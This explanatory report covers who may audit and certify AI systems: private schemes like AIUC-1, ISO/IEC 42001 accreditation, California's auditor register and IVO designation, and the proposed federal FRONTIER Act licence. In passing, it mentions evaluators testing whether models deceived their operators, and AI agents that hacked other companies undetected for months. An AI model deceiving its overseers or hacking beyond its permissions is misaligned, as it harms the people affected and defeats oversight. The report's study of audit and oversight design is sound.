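# Who May Audit AI: Accreditation and Eligibility Rules for AI Auditors and Certificate Issuers

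## What an AI audit certificate is and who vouches for its issuer

In an AI audit, an outside auditor checks an AI system, or the company that builds or runs it, against stated criteria and reports the result. The company is called the auditee. Many audits end in a report that only the auditee reads. Others end in a certificate, a signed statement that something met the criteria on a particular date, which the auditee can show to others. The AI industry uses the term "evaluators" for organisations that test what a model can do or how it behaves, and only some of them act as auditors.

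People use certificates to make decisions about systems they cannot inspect, such as when choosing a supplier, setting an insurance premium or investing in a company. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat auditing, insurance, procurement and investors' due diligence as connected ways of pricing AI risk, and argue for standardised disclosures to support them. Audits can also matter in court. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect a credible audit to help a company show, after something has gone wrong, that it took reasonable care when it adopted an AI system. California's legislature went less far, making an audit to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page (2026).

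Rules about who may issue these statements are recent and patchy. California passed two laws in September 2026, with main deadlines in 2028 and 2029. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for the bodies that certify companies' management of AI, dates from July 2025. Elsewhere, private schemes set their own terms, or the organization being audited chooses its own auditor.

### From request to reliance

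Cresta sells an AI platform for customer service, built around agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In 2026 it became the first company that Sensiba, an accounting firm in San José, audited against AIUC-1. This is a standard for AI agents from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Two press releases, one from Sensiba (2026) and one from a competing firm, Schellman (2026), give the steps of the scheme:

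1. The auditee asks for certification and engages an auditor from AIUC's list.
2. The auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and writes up the evidence.
3. AIUC runs its own technical tests, including thousands of adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make the agent misbehave.
4. AIUC issues the certificate and tests the agent again every quarter.

AIUC also decided that Sensiba was fit to do step 2. It gave Sensiba provisional status in the summer of 2026, watched the firm carry out the Cresta audit (a "witness audit"), and then granted full status, which Sensiba announced on November 4. Cresta's customers can ask for the certificate before they let an agent talk to their own customers.

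AIUC therefore writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the product and signs the certificate. It also sells insurance for AI agents. An insurer that covers certified agents loses money when a certificate is wrong, so AIUC has a financial reason to be careful, which most scheme owners (the bodies that write certification schemes) lack. But neither Sensiba nor Schellman names any outside body that checks AIUC.

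The older chain, for certificates against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, splits these jobs up. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish the standard. A certification body audits the company and signs the certificate. An accreditation body, usually one per country, vouches for the certification body. On April 24, 2026, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited Aprio (2026), a large US accounting firm, to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB's finding covers the consistency, competence and impartiality of Aprio's certification work, not the AI of Aprio's clients. Aprio suggests that its clients will use their certificates to answer buyers' tenders and security questionnaires.

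### What gets certified

Sensiba's certificate and Aprio's cover different things, but a buyer can easily confuse them. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) calls the thing being audited the "audit object" and lists uncertainty about it among the field's main problems. Four audit objects matter here.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard that sets requirements for how an organisation establishes, maintains and improves its handling of AI. A certificate shows that a company's procedures satisfied an auditor, not that any particular product is safe. Two certified companies could sell agents of very different quality. Marketing tends to overstate what the certificate shows. For example, PwC Canada (2026) advertised its ISO/IEC 42001 service as a way for organisations to "prove their AI is trustworthy", which is more than a management-system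 standard can support.

An AIUC-1 certificate covers a product, specifically a named agent or agent system. It does not cover the company's other products, and it provides little evidence about the same agent in an untested setup. Most agents run on a large model from another developer. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on such a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

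**A model's tested behaviour.** An evaluator tests a model and reports what it did, such as whether it could help with a cyberattack or whether it deceived its operators. The report usually gives no pass or fail, partly because nobody has agreed on a pass mark. Faveri and colleagues ask whether a system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81%, and have no answer. The model may still behave in ways that the tests failed to provoke, and the results don't show whether the developer follows its own safety procedures. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as an ordinary user, and few looked at how developers govern risk. A few evaluators have since gained better access.

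**Computing hardware or capacity.** Here, a compute certificate means any third-party statement about AI chips or computing capacity, such as their performance, location, quantity or availability. Similar-looking documents often cover something else. Isometric's *Data centers, certified* offers a certificate for a facility's power, water, air, noise and community benefits, but that certificate doesn't show how many chips the facility holds or whether they are available to rent. A price index, even an accurate one, doesn't show whether a seller has any chips. For example, the futures that the derivatives exchange CME Group (2026) announced in August track the hourly rental price of an Nvidia H100 or B200 chip.

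All four kinds of certificate become outdated. One that covers procedures may stay accurate for a year or more. But Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions about constantly revised AI systems can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them fail. AIUC's quarterly retests only partly address this, because up to three months can pass between tests.

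### Five kinds of admission

An issuer can gain its standing in five ways, which differ in what somebody checks beforehand and what the issuer could lose afterwards.

| Kind of admission | Check before entry | What the issuer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The applicant has supplied the required information and paid any fee | Its place on a public list |
| Designation | A government finds that the applicant meets published criteria | The title, and any task that the law reserves for title-holders |
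| Licence | A government finds that the applicant meets the legal conditions for doing the work | The right to do the work |
| Accreditation | A higher body finds the applicant competent and impartial, measured against a standard for certifiers, laboratories or inspectors | The accredited status, and the weight it lends to certificates |
| Private approved list | Whatever the list's owner decides to check | Business under that one scheme |

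California's new register of AI auditors requires mainly information from applicants, but removal from it can be a heavy penalty. From 2029, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an unregistered person may not sell or conduct the audits that the law covers, so an auditor removed from the register loses that work much as if it had lost a licence. Under another California law, SB 813, auditors face a closer check but lose less if they are removed. A state agency can designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) after reviewing their expertise, methods and conflicts of interest, and can withdraw the designation for failings such as misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary, and no developer has to hire an IVO, so an auditor without the designation can keep working, provided it registers where registration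 is compulsory.

Full licensing of AI auditors is still a proposal in the United States. In June 2025, the policy nonprofit Fathom proposed that government license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to test AI companies against safety criteria. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Fathom then helped draft the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill centred on IVOs that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026.

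Press releases are an unreliable guide to who is accredited. Sensiba describes itself as "fully accredited" for AIUC-1, but its status comes from the scheme's private owner, so in the table's terms it is on an approved list. PwC Canada announced ISO/IEC 42001 "accreditation services" when it was selling certification. Schellman holds both kinds of status: ANAB accredits it for ISO/IEC 42001, and AIUC approves it for AIUC-1. The main difference is whether the body vouching for the auditor is accountable to anyone, rather than how strict the test is, because a witness audit is a serious test whoever runs it. National accreditation bodies generally have government recognition and follow international rules, while AIUC can change its entry terms at any time.

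### Why the choice of issuer matters

A certificate is useful because its readers do not have to repeat the audit, but that also makes it hard for them to tell a good audit from a poor one. A careless auditor may give almost any system a clean result. The evidence consists largely of confidential code, logs and interviews, and Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators usually work under custom contracts whose terms neither regulators nor the public can see.

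In a hypothetical market, seven in ten companies seeking a certificate deserve one. A strict auditor passes 95% of the deserving companies and 10% of the others, so about 96% of its certificates are correct. A lax auditor passes every deserving company and 80% of the others, so about 74% of its certificates are correct. Both issue the same kind of document, which makes it hard for a buyer to tell which certificates are more reliable. The lax auditor's figure would probably be even lower in practice, because companies that expect to fail have good reason to choose it, making its applicants worse than average.

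Experience corrects this only slowly, because serious failures are rare and when one happens the auditor can often point to an update made after the certificate date. The auditee usually picks and pays the auditor, and it is the only party that benefits even if the pass is undeserved. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the auditor register, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that evaluators have told her they need to be careful so that companies will let them back in.

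Admission rules address the problem by having someone with more access and expertise than the buyer judge the auditor. Whether this works depends on who does the judging. Faveri and colleagues point out that organisations which train and credential auditors also compete for customers, and may lower their own standards to be cheaper and faster. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard* reports that the British Standards Institution, which published the UK edition of ISO/IEC 42006, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked audit providers. The warning is plausible, though the institution has a commercial interest in standards.

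There is a case for relying less on credentials. In a 2024 report, the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, accepted that professional standards could strengthen audits but worried that strict or concentrated credentialing would further limit an already short supply of auditors. It thought that openness about an audit's methods and goals might be the most important check on quality. This looks right for consumer-facing systems that outsiders can test themselves, but it is harder to apply to the most capable models, where much of the evidence has to stay secret for security reasons. In contrast to the NTIA, Brundage and colleagues list an accreditation programme among the steps for increasing the supply of auditors without lowering quality. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation, so that audits do not become a checkbox exercise.

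### Who does the work

The evaluators with the closest access to leading AI developers are mostly small nonprofits. The best known, METR, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, but its income is growing fast. It announced commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, puts the team at six people. Apollo Research and Transluce do related work, and SecureBio covers biological risks. These groups came to the work through research and developers' invitations, and no regulator admitted them.

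Accounting and consulting firms have far more people and an existing assurance business. Schellman, Sensiba, Aprio and PwC Canada all added AI certificates to their established work on information security. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will instead test Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in capacity for such testing over five years, and acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The rest are start-ups, including AIUC and Vals AI. Vals AI builds industry-specific tests and grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, CNBC reports. City AM reported in 2025 that hundreds of firms in Britain alone offered some form of AI assurance, many of them AI developers themselves.

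Safety audits now have entry rules in some places, at least on paper, but there is no established general market in compute certificates with settled rules about who may issue them. *The Basis of Intelligence*, from the law firm Cahill, describes compute as a market "financialized before it has been fully standardized". Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) reports that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission was still asking in a public consultation which form of compute a contract should refer to and how to standardise it. CME Group had planned to start trading its compute futures on October 5, but Campbell's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported in September that regulatory approval would not arrive in time. Those contracts settle in cash, so nobody needs to certify a chip to trade them. For customers who want actual chips, the closest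 equivalent to an entry rule is a private approved list, such as the one for NVIDIA's marketplace, *Reserve large-scale GPU capacity for AI workloads*, where NVIDIA verifies both the buyers and the cloud companies that sell to them.

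## Registration, designation and licensing by governments in the United States

California is the first US state to regulate who may audit AI, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's two laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and SB 813 provides for the designation of independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires AI companies to be audited. A California state report and a bill in Congress both propose licensing auditors.

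Some sources on California's SB 813 describe an older version of the bill, which would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. GovBuddy prints a summary of that version above the enacted text. An analysis from the California State Assembly also describes the older version, in which the commission would have written both minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply. The enacted law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency instead of a commission. The agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, will run the register.

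### California's register of auditors

The register applies only to a "covered AI audit". The enacted text of AB 1405 on CalMatters defines this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs for compliance with state law. For example, California requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of whether a developer does so would probably count. Sensiba's audit of Cresta against AIUC-1, a private standard, probably would not count, and neither would most tests of what a model can do. The Mondaq summary describes registration at one point as mandatory for "all AI auditors", which is too broad.

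To register, an auditor gives the agency six things:

1. its business name
2. its contact details
3. a list of the California laws under which it conducts covered audits
4. any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
5. a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
6. a standard operating procedure, which refers to any standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid

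A customer can learn much about the quality of the work only from the last item, and the auditor may redact trade secrets from it. An auditor with no certifications can still register. The law gives no grounds for refusing a complete filing, although the agency may add regulations. A registered auditor has 90 days to report any change that makes its published information materially wrong.

The agency then gives the auditor a registration number and publishes the filing online. The website must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement by the state. The auditor must also display its number on all advertising for covered audits, but the law does not require the disclaimer there, so customers may well mistake the number for a licence number.

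The agency will set an annual fee, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. In August 2025, the Senate Committee on Appropriations reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 200 auditors registered and their fees covered all of that, each would pay $25,000 to $50,000 a year. Fees of that size would burden a start-up with eight employees far more than a large accounting firm. The legislature could keep fees lower by paying part of the cost from general funds.

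Most of AB 1405's requirements apply after registration. An auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and must meet rules on independence and competence. It must give the auditee a report covering the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any gaps in the access it had. The report must also state whether the auditee followed its own safety protocols and, where appropriate, suggest remedies for deficiencies. The auditor must sign and date a statement that it conducted the audit as the law requires, which is the closest thing to a certificate in AB 1405. The law doesn't require the auditor to declare the AI system safe or give it a pass or fail.

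The auditor must keep the report and its supporting evidence for at least ten years, but it doesn't have to send them to the state. The agency is therefore unlikely to see a bad audit unless somebody complains. Any individual may report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. The law protects an auditor's employees, the people most likely to know about violations, when they report them. The agency keeps misconduct reports for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years, and shares them with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. The law doesn't require the agency to publish these reports, so an auditor's public entry might show no complaints even if the agency has received many.

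A violation is grounds for removal from the register and for referral to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law doesn't state how long a removal lasts or when the auditor may reapply.

Starting on January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bans offering, selling or conducting covered audits without registration. However, it sets no fine for unregistered work, and its provisions on investigation and removal cover only registered auditors. The state would probably have to rely on more general laws, such as its ban on unlawful business practices, to stop someone who never registered.

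#### The route for accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms have to register too, but they can then follow their profession's rules instead of some of those in AB 1405. If they comply with California's accountancy law and with the ethics code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), AB 1405 treats them as meeting its independence rules. It also treats their reports as complete if the reports address the required subject matter. This reporting exemption applies to the report that goes to the auditee, and accountants still have to submit the six-part filing in full. The bill's official digest, however, describes it as an exemption from some requirements about "reporting information to the agency".

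Discipline also works differently for accountants. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. It is unclear whether the agency could remove the firm from the register before the board finishes.

This arrangement is reasonable in that accountants can already lose their licences, and a second set of independence rules would add cost without necessarily adding protection. But the board's experience is in financial work, and an accountant can satisfy every AICPA rule on independence while knowing little about how AI models fail. The route also favours accounting firms over the nonprofits and start-ups that do most of the technical testing, because those groups have no professional regime to rely on.

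### Designation as an independent verification organization

SB 813 requires more from applicants. An auditor applying to become an IVO must submit its qualifications, evidence that it meets the agency's published criteria, and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. It must also supply documents that let the agency verify this information. The agency then decides whether the applicant has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. SB 813 requires the criteria to take into account at least risk assessment, technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence, and leaves the rest to the agency.

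To do this, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and accept audit reports prepared for substantially similar purposes if the reports meet SB 813's requirements. Mondaq's summary gives ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of a framework whose audits might be reused this way after a gap analysis.

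Applicants choose their own methods, so two IVOs could test the same model differently and both comply with the rules. That is sensible while nobody knows which tests work best. It also means that buyers will know from the title "IVO" that the state has reviewed an auditor's methods, but not what the auditor tested.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These have to take account of:

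- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

None of these leads to automatic removal. The law lets the agency decide how serious a lapse has to be. It doesn't mention harm later caused by systems the IVO assessed favourably, which is the most direct sign of a poor IVO.

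Every year, starting at least 12 months after designation, an IVO must report to the agency and the legislature. It must summarise its standards and methods and describe any changes to its application information, its governance or the funding sources that bear on its independence. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The report need not include the number of audits carried out, problems found or clients turned away, so legislators will learn much less about how strict each IVO is than about how it says it works.

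Under AB 1405, the state declines to endorse the auditor, while under SB 813 it declines to endorse any AI system or model. SB 813 has no such disclaimer for the IVO, which makes sense because designation is a finding in the IVO's favour. An AI company could still imply that the state endorses its model by advertising that a "state-designated" organisation had verified it.

#### What an audit is worth in court

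Companies' main incentive to pay for an audit under SB 813 is a one-sentence provision on lawsuits. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the agency's chosen standards is relevant but does not settle the case. The law firm writing on Mondaq finds the provision's exact meaning unclear and thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The wording refers to a standard that the agency has identified but doesn't mention IVOs, so an audit by an ordinary registered auditor could apparently count as much as one by an IVO. That weakens the reason to seek designation or to pay extra for a designated auditor. The wording also makes the audit relevant without stating which side it helps. A company could use a clean report to show care, while an injured person could use a report full of unresolved problems to show that the company knew about them. Some companies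 may therefore prefer not to have an audit report.

SB 813 also leaves unclear how the two tiers relate. It defines an IVO as an AI auditor that conducts covered audits, but adds that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register with the agency. The second provision seems designed to let in groups like METR, which mainly study what models can do. Mondaq's summary describes designation as a tier built on top of registration. That will be true for IVOs that sell covered audits, since the ban applies to them too. The agency will need to clarify whether a group that only tests models would have to register first.

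### How the executive order moved the dates

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed nine days after the laws, directed the agency to work faster. The order cites attempts to use AI to make bioweapons, and AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

| Step | Date in the law | Date after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes IVO application requirements, criteria and procedures | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
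| Register, fees and misconduct reporting are in place, and the agency starts issuing numbers | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered covered audits begins | January 1, 2029 | No change |

Mondaq's summary gives the register's deadline as May 1, 2027 in one place and December 1, 2027 in another. The order shows that the December date is correct, because its second paragraph sets that date and cites the Government Code section on the register. The May date comes from the first paragraph, which cites the section on IVOs.

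The order doesn't mention the section that contains the ban. A governor can tell a state agency to finish a task early, but making a ban on private businesses take effect sooner would normally require a new law. Registration will therefore be voluntary for 13 months. Auditors who register will take on the law's duties and expose themselves to misconduct reports, which their unregistered competitors will avoid, but they will get a registration number to advertise. This period might show whether customers care about registration, though early registrants will probably be the more careful firms and so may look better than the market as a whole.

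Neither the law nor the order sets a date by which the agency must designate its first IVO. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the state, so if the agency misses the new deadlines, only the later statutory dates will bind it.

### States that chose differently

Illinois's 2026 law, SB 315, requires companies to have annual audits from 2028 but creates no register or licence for auditors. California, by contrast, regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. An auditor struck off in California could apparently still carry out audits in Illinois, because California's ban appears to concern only audits of compliance with its own laws.

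California may create a register and a designation process but find little demand for either. Illinois guarantees demand by requiring audits, but a company that doesn't want one has an incentive to choose a cheap, undemanding auditor. A study in Virginia and a bill in Minnesota address related questions, but neither authorizes anyone to perform audits.

### The idea behind a licence

Licensing combines the two approaches by requiring companies to be audited and limiting who can audit them. In AI policy, the idea goes back to "regulatory markets", which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark later co-founded Anthropic. They argued that legislatures lack the specialist knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation doesn't make companies answer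 to the public.

In their model, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government checks their results and can withdraw the licence of one that fails.

The model depends heavily on that last step. If companies can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient, and only the threat of losing a licence stops regulators from competing to be lenient. But to carry out the threat, the government has to recognise poor oversight, which takes some of the expertise it was supposed to lack. This is easier where failures are frequent and countable, because the government could, for instance, compare the accident rates of companies under different regulators. For catastrophic AI risks, there may be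 no accidents to compare before a catastrophe happens.

SB 813 follows this model in letting applicants propose their own methods and letting the state withdraw its approval, but it does not require developers to buy services from the approved applicants.

### California's proposal to license IVOs

The executive order also called for recommendations on stronger laws by November 16, 2026. It listed four ideas to examine, three of which would give IVOs new work. Under those three, IVOs could work inside AI developers' offices, verify the safety documents that developers already file, and check that developers can shut their models down.

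The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that California license IVOs. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that failed to stay sufficiently independent or technically expert. Officials might also assign auditors to companies. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu news agency report, licensed IVOs would turn the state's baseline safety standards into test procedures and assess developers continuously. They would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings.

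This would give an IVO more to lose than its title, because if the law required the largest developers to use a licensed IVO, one that lost its licence would lose all of that work. The report's proposal would also require IVOs to hand over their findings, whereas SB 813 requires them to send the state an annual account of their methods.

The report clearly shows Hadfield's influence. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California's office, lists her among the four outside experts who advised on the report. But the report departs from regulatory markets in at least one respect, because state assignment would remove the company's choice of regulator and much of the competition.

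One recommendation may conflict with the rest. CalMatters reports that the state would add a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors and use the money for CalCompute, a planned public cloud for AI. If the surcharge were a percentage of the fee, a more thorough audit would incur a larger surcharge, giving companies another reason to prefer a brief one. A flat charge, or one based on the developer's size, would avoid this.

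The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature enacts them, and its members cannot introduce new bills until they return on December 7, 2026. Newsom will also soon hand over to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but he did not mention licensing auditors in that statement.

### The federal licence in the FRONTIER Act

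The most detailed licensing proposal is federal. It first appeared in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft* (2026) records a licence requirement for IVOs in section 112. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills and put the licence requirement in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on July 23.

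#### Which companies would need a licensed auditor

The bill has two kinds of audit, and only one needs a licensed auditor. The bill applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A "large" developer is one that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would have to hire a third party every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The third party must have demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer, but does not need a licence. Illinois takes a similar approach.

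A "very large" developer is one with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. It would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would judge whether the framework and the developer's safety measures are good enough. The distinction is sensible because checking whether a company did what it promised is ordinary audit work, whereas deciding whether the promises were adequate takes much more judgement, and a mistake could have far worse consequences.

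#### Who would grant the licence, and on what grounds

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would grant licences, with advice from expert panels. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from the bill's enactment to write the detailed rules. Each applicant would submit a plan that sets out:

- its proposed tests and methods
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it
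- how it would keep its methods up to date
- any subcontractors
- the technical qualifications of the people doing the work

The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant has shown it is independent of the AI industry, and that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

Taken literally, the second finding might disqualify every assessor, because an assessor can find problems and recommend solutions but cannot ensure that a developer's model is safe. More likely, the Under Secretary would interpret the requirement loosely, and the public would then learn less from the finding than its wording suggests.

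"Acceptable" also has an unusual definition. The safeguards must be adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a developer expects $100 billion in benefits from a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes on a simple calculation, but many people would not call a 1% chance of such a disaster acceptable. Two careful IVOs could also reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence because they valued the benefits differently, and a developer would have good reason to hire the more optimistic one.

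#### How long it would last

The bill's sections on licensing set no expiry date and no renewal process, so a licence would last until the Under Secretary revoked it, unless the later rules added a term. Revocation would be compulsory after any of six findings:

1. The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
3. A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
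4. Models that it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.
5. New technology has made its methods obsolete.
6. It has failed to meet its other obligations under the bill.

The fourth ground is the closest to Clark and Hadfield's idea of judging regulators by results. An IVO can avoid it by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. This should encourage IVOs to report problems. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to spot. The fifth ground partly substitutes for a renewal date, but only if somebody in government checks whether the methods still work. The bill provides a way to do this, since the Under Secretary could order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings.

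#### What a licensed IVO would do

An IVO would report at least every six months, sending its report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not negotiate over the final wording first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the IVO another seven to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model.

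These provisions address outdated certificates better than anything in California's two laws. They would also make an IVO more like a permanent inspector than a visiting auditor, and few existing organisations have the staff for that.

The bill allows for a shortage of IVOs. Very large developers would not have to retain one until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with the capacity to take on a client. If Congress passed the bill on January 1, 2027, and the rules and first licence both came 180 days later, the requirement would begin in mid-2028, but it would never begin if no organisation qualified. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

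#### Protection from lawsuits

A licence would also make an IVO immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed while licensed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity would therefore cover carelessness, and even dishonesty if the harm was purely financial.

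The argument for immunity is that small organisations could not do the work without it. A single claim could exceed the lifetime income of a nonprofit like METR, and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. But immunity removes one of the main pressures for careful work in a system that already lets developers choose their IVO. The bill sets fines for developers of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, but none for IVOs. The threat of revocation would therefore be almost the only pressure on IVOs to work carefully.

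Fathom (2026), which developed and promotes the IVO model, praises the bill for holding verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" and for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves inadequate. The bill supports the second claim better than the first. Fathom wants one major change, giving the government more ways to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

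#### Where the bill stands

The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that on September 17 Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He said the parts of the original package could be recombined into a single bill in time for a December floor vote, but complained that the process was "frustratingly slow".

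Outside audits are among the less controversial parts of the package. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told the same conference that both the large developers and safety advocates supported third-party auditing. The disagreement is mostly over state powers. The June draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, and Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". If Congress adopted that provision, it could block a California requirement for developers to use state-licensed IVOs, and might end Illinois's audit requirement before the first audits were due. California's register would be less exposed because it regulates auditors, but it would be less useful if the state laws that auditors check compliance with no longer applied.

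## Accreditation under international standards and designation in the European Union

California's register and its IVO title won't exist in practice until 2027 at the earliest. Certification bodies in fields such as food safety and information security have worked for decades under a different system, international accreditation, which now covers AI as well. Accreditation is usually voluntary, and a firm can lawfully sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without it. The European Union also requires that some AI systems be assessed before they are sold there by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work.

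### How a certification body becomes accredited

A certification body applies to an accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States. The process usually has six steps:

1. The applicant names the scope it wants, such as certifying AI management systems, and sends in its procedures and staff records.
2. Assessors from the accreditation body review these documents and point out gaps.
3. The assessors visit the applicant's offices, interview staff and read files from past audits.
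4. They watch the applicant's auditors carry out a real audit of a client.
5. Someone who took no part in the assessment decides whether to grant accreditation, and for what scope.
6. The assessors return for surveillance at least every two years, and reassess the whole scope within five.

Watching a real audit is probably the most revealing step, because an applicant can write excellent procedures that its auditors ignore. But the auditors know they are being watched, and the assessors see only a small sample of the applicant's clients.

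Every few years, a team from foreign accreditation bodies reviews each accreditation body by reading its files and accompanying its assessors on their visits. In Europe, a network called European co-operation for Accreditation runs these peer reviews, as the German trade article *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung* explains. Bodies that pass can join a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members accept one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. A buyer in Germany can then rely on a certificate from a firm that ANAB accredited, without asking for a German accreditation too. The arrangement covers only specified activities, so a body recognized for quality management isn't automatically recognized for AI.

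A weakness of peer review is that reviewers have some reason to be lenient, since they will later be reviewed themselves. EU law removes another reason for leniency, the risk of losing clients to a competitor, by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body and barring these bodies from competing with each other. In the United States, ANAB has competitors, so a certification body that finds it too demanding can apply elsewhere.

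### How the standards fit together

| Standard | Who has to follow it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Other accreditation bodies, through peer review |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certification bodies for management systems of any kind | The accreditation body |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certification bodies for AI management systems, in addition to ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The accreditation body |
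| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company that wants a certificate | The certification body |

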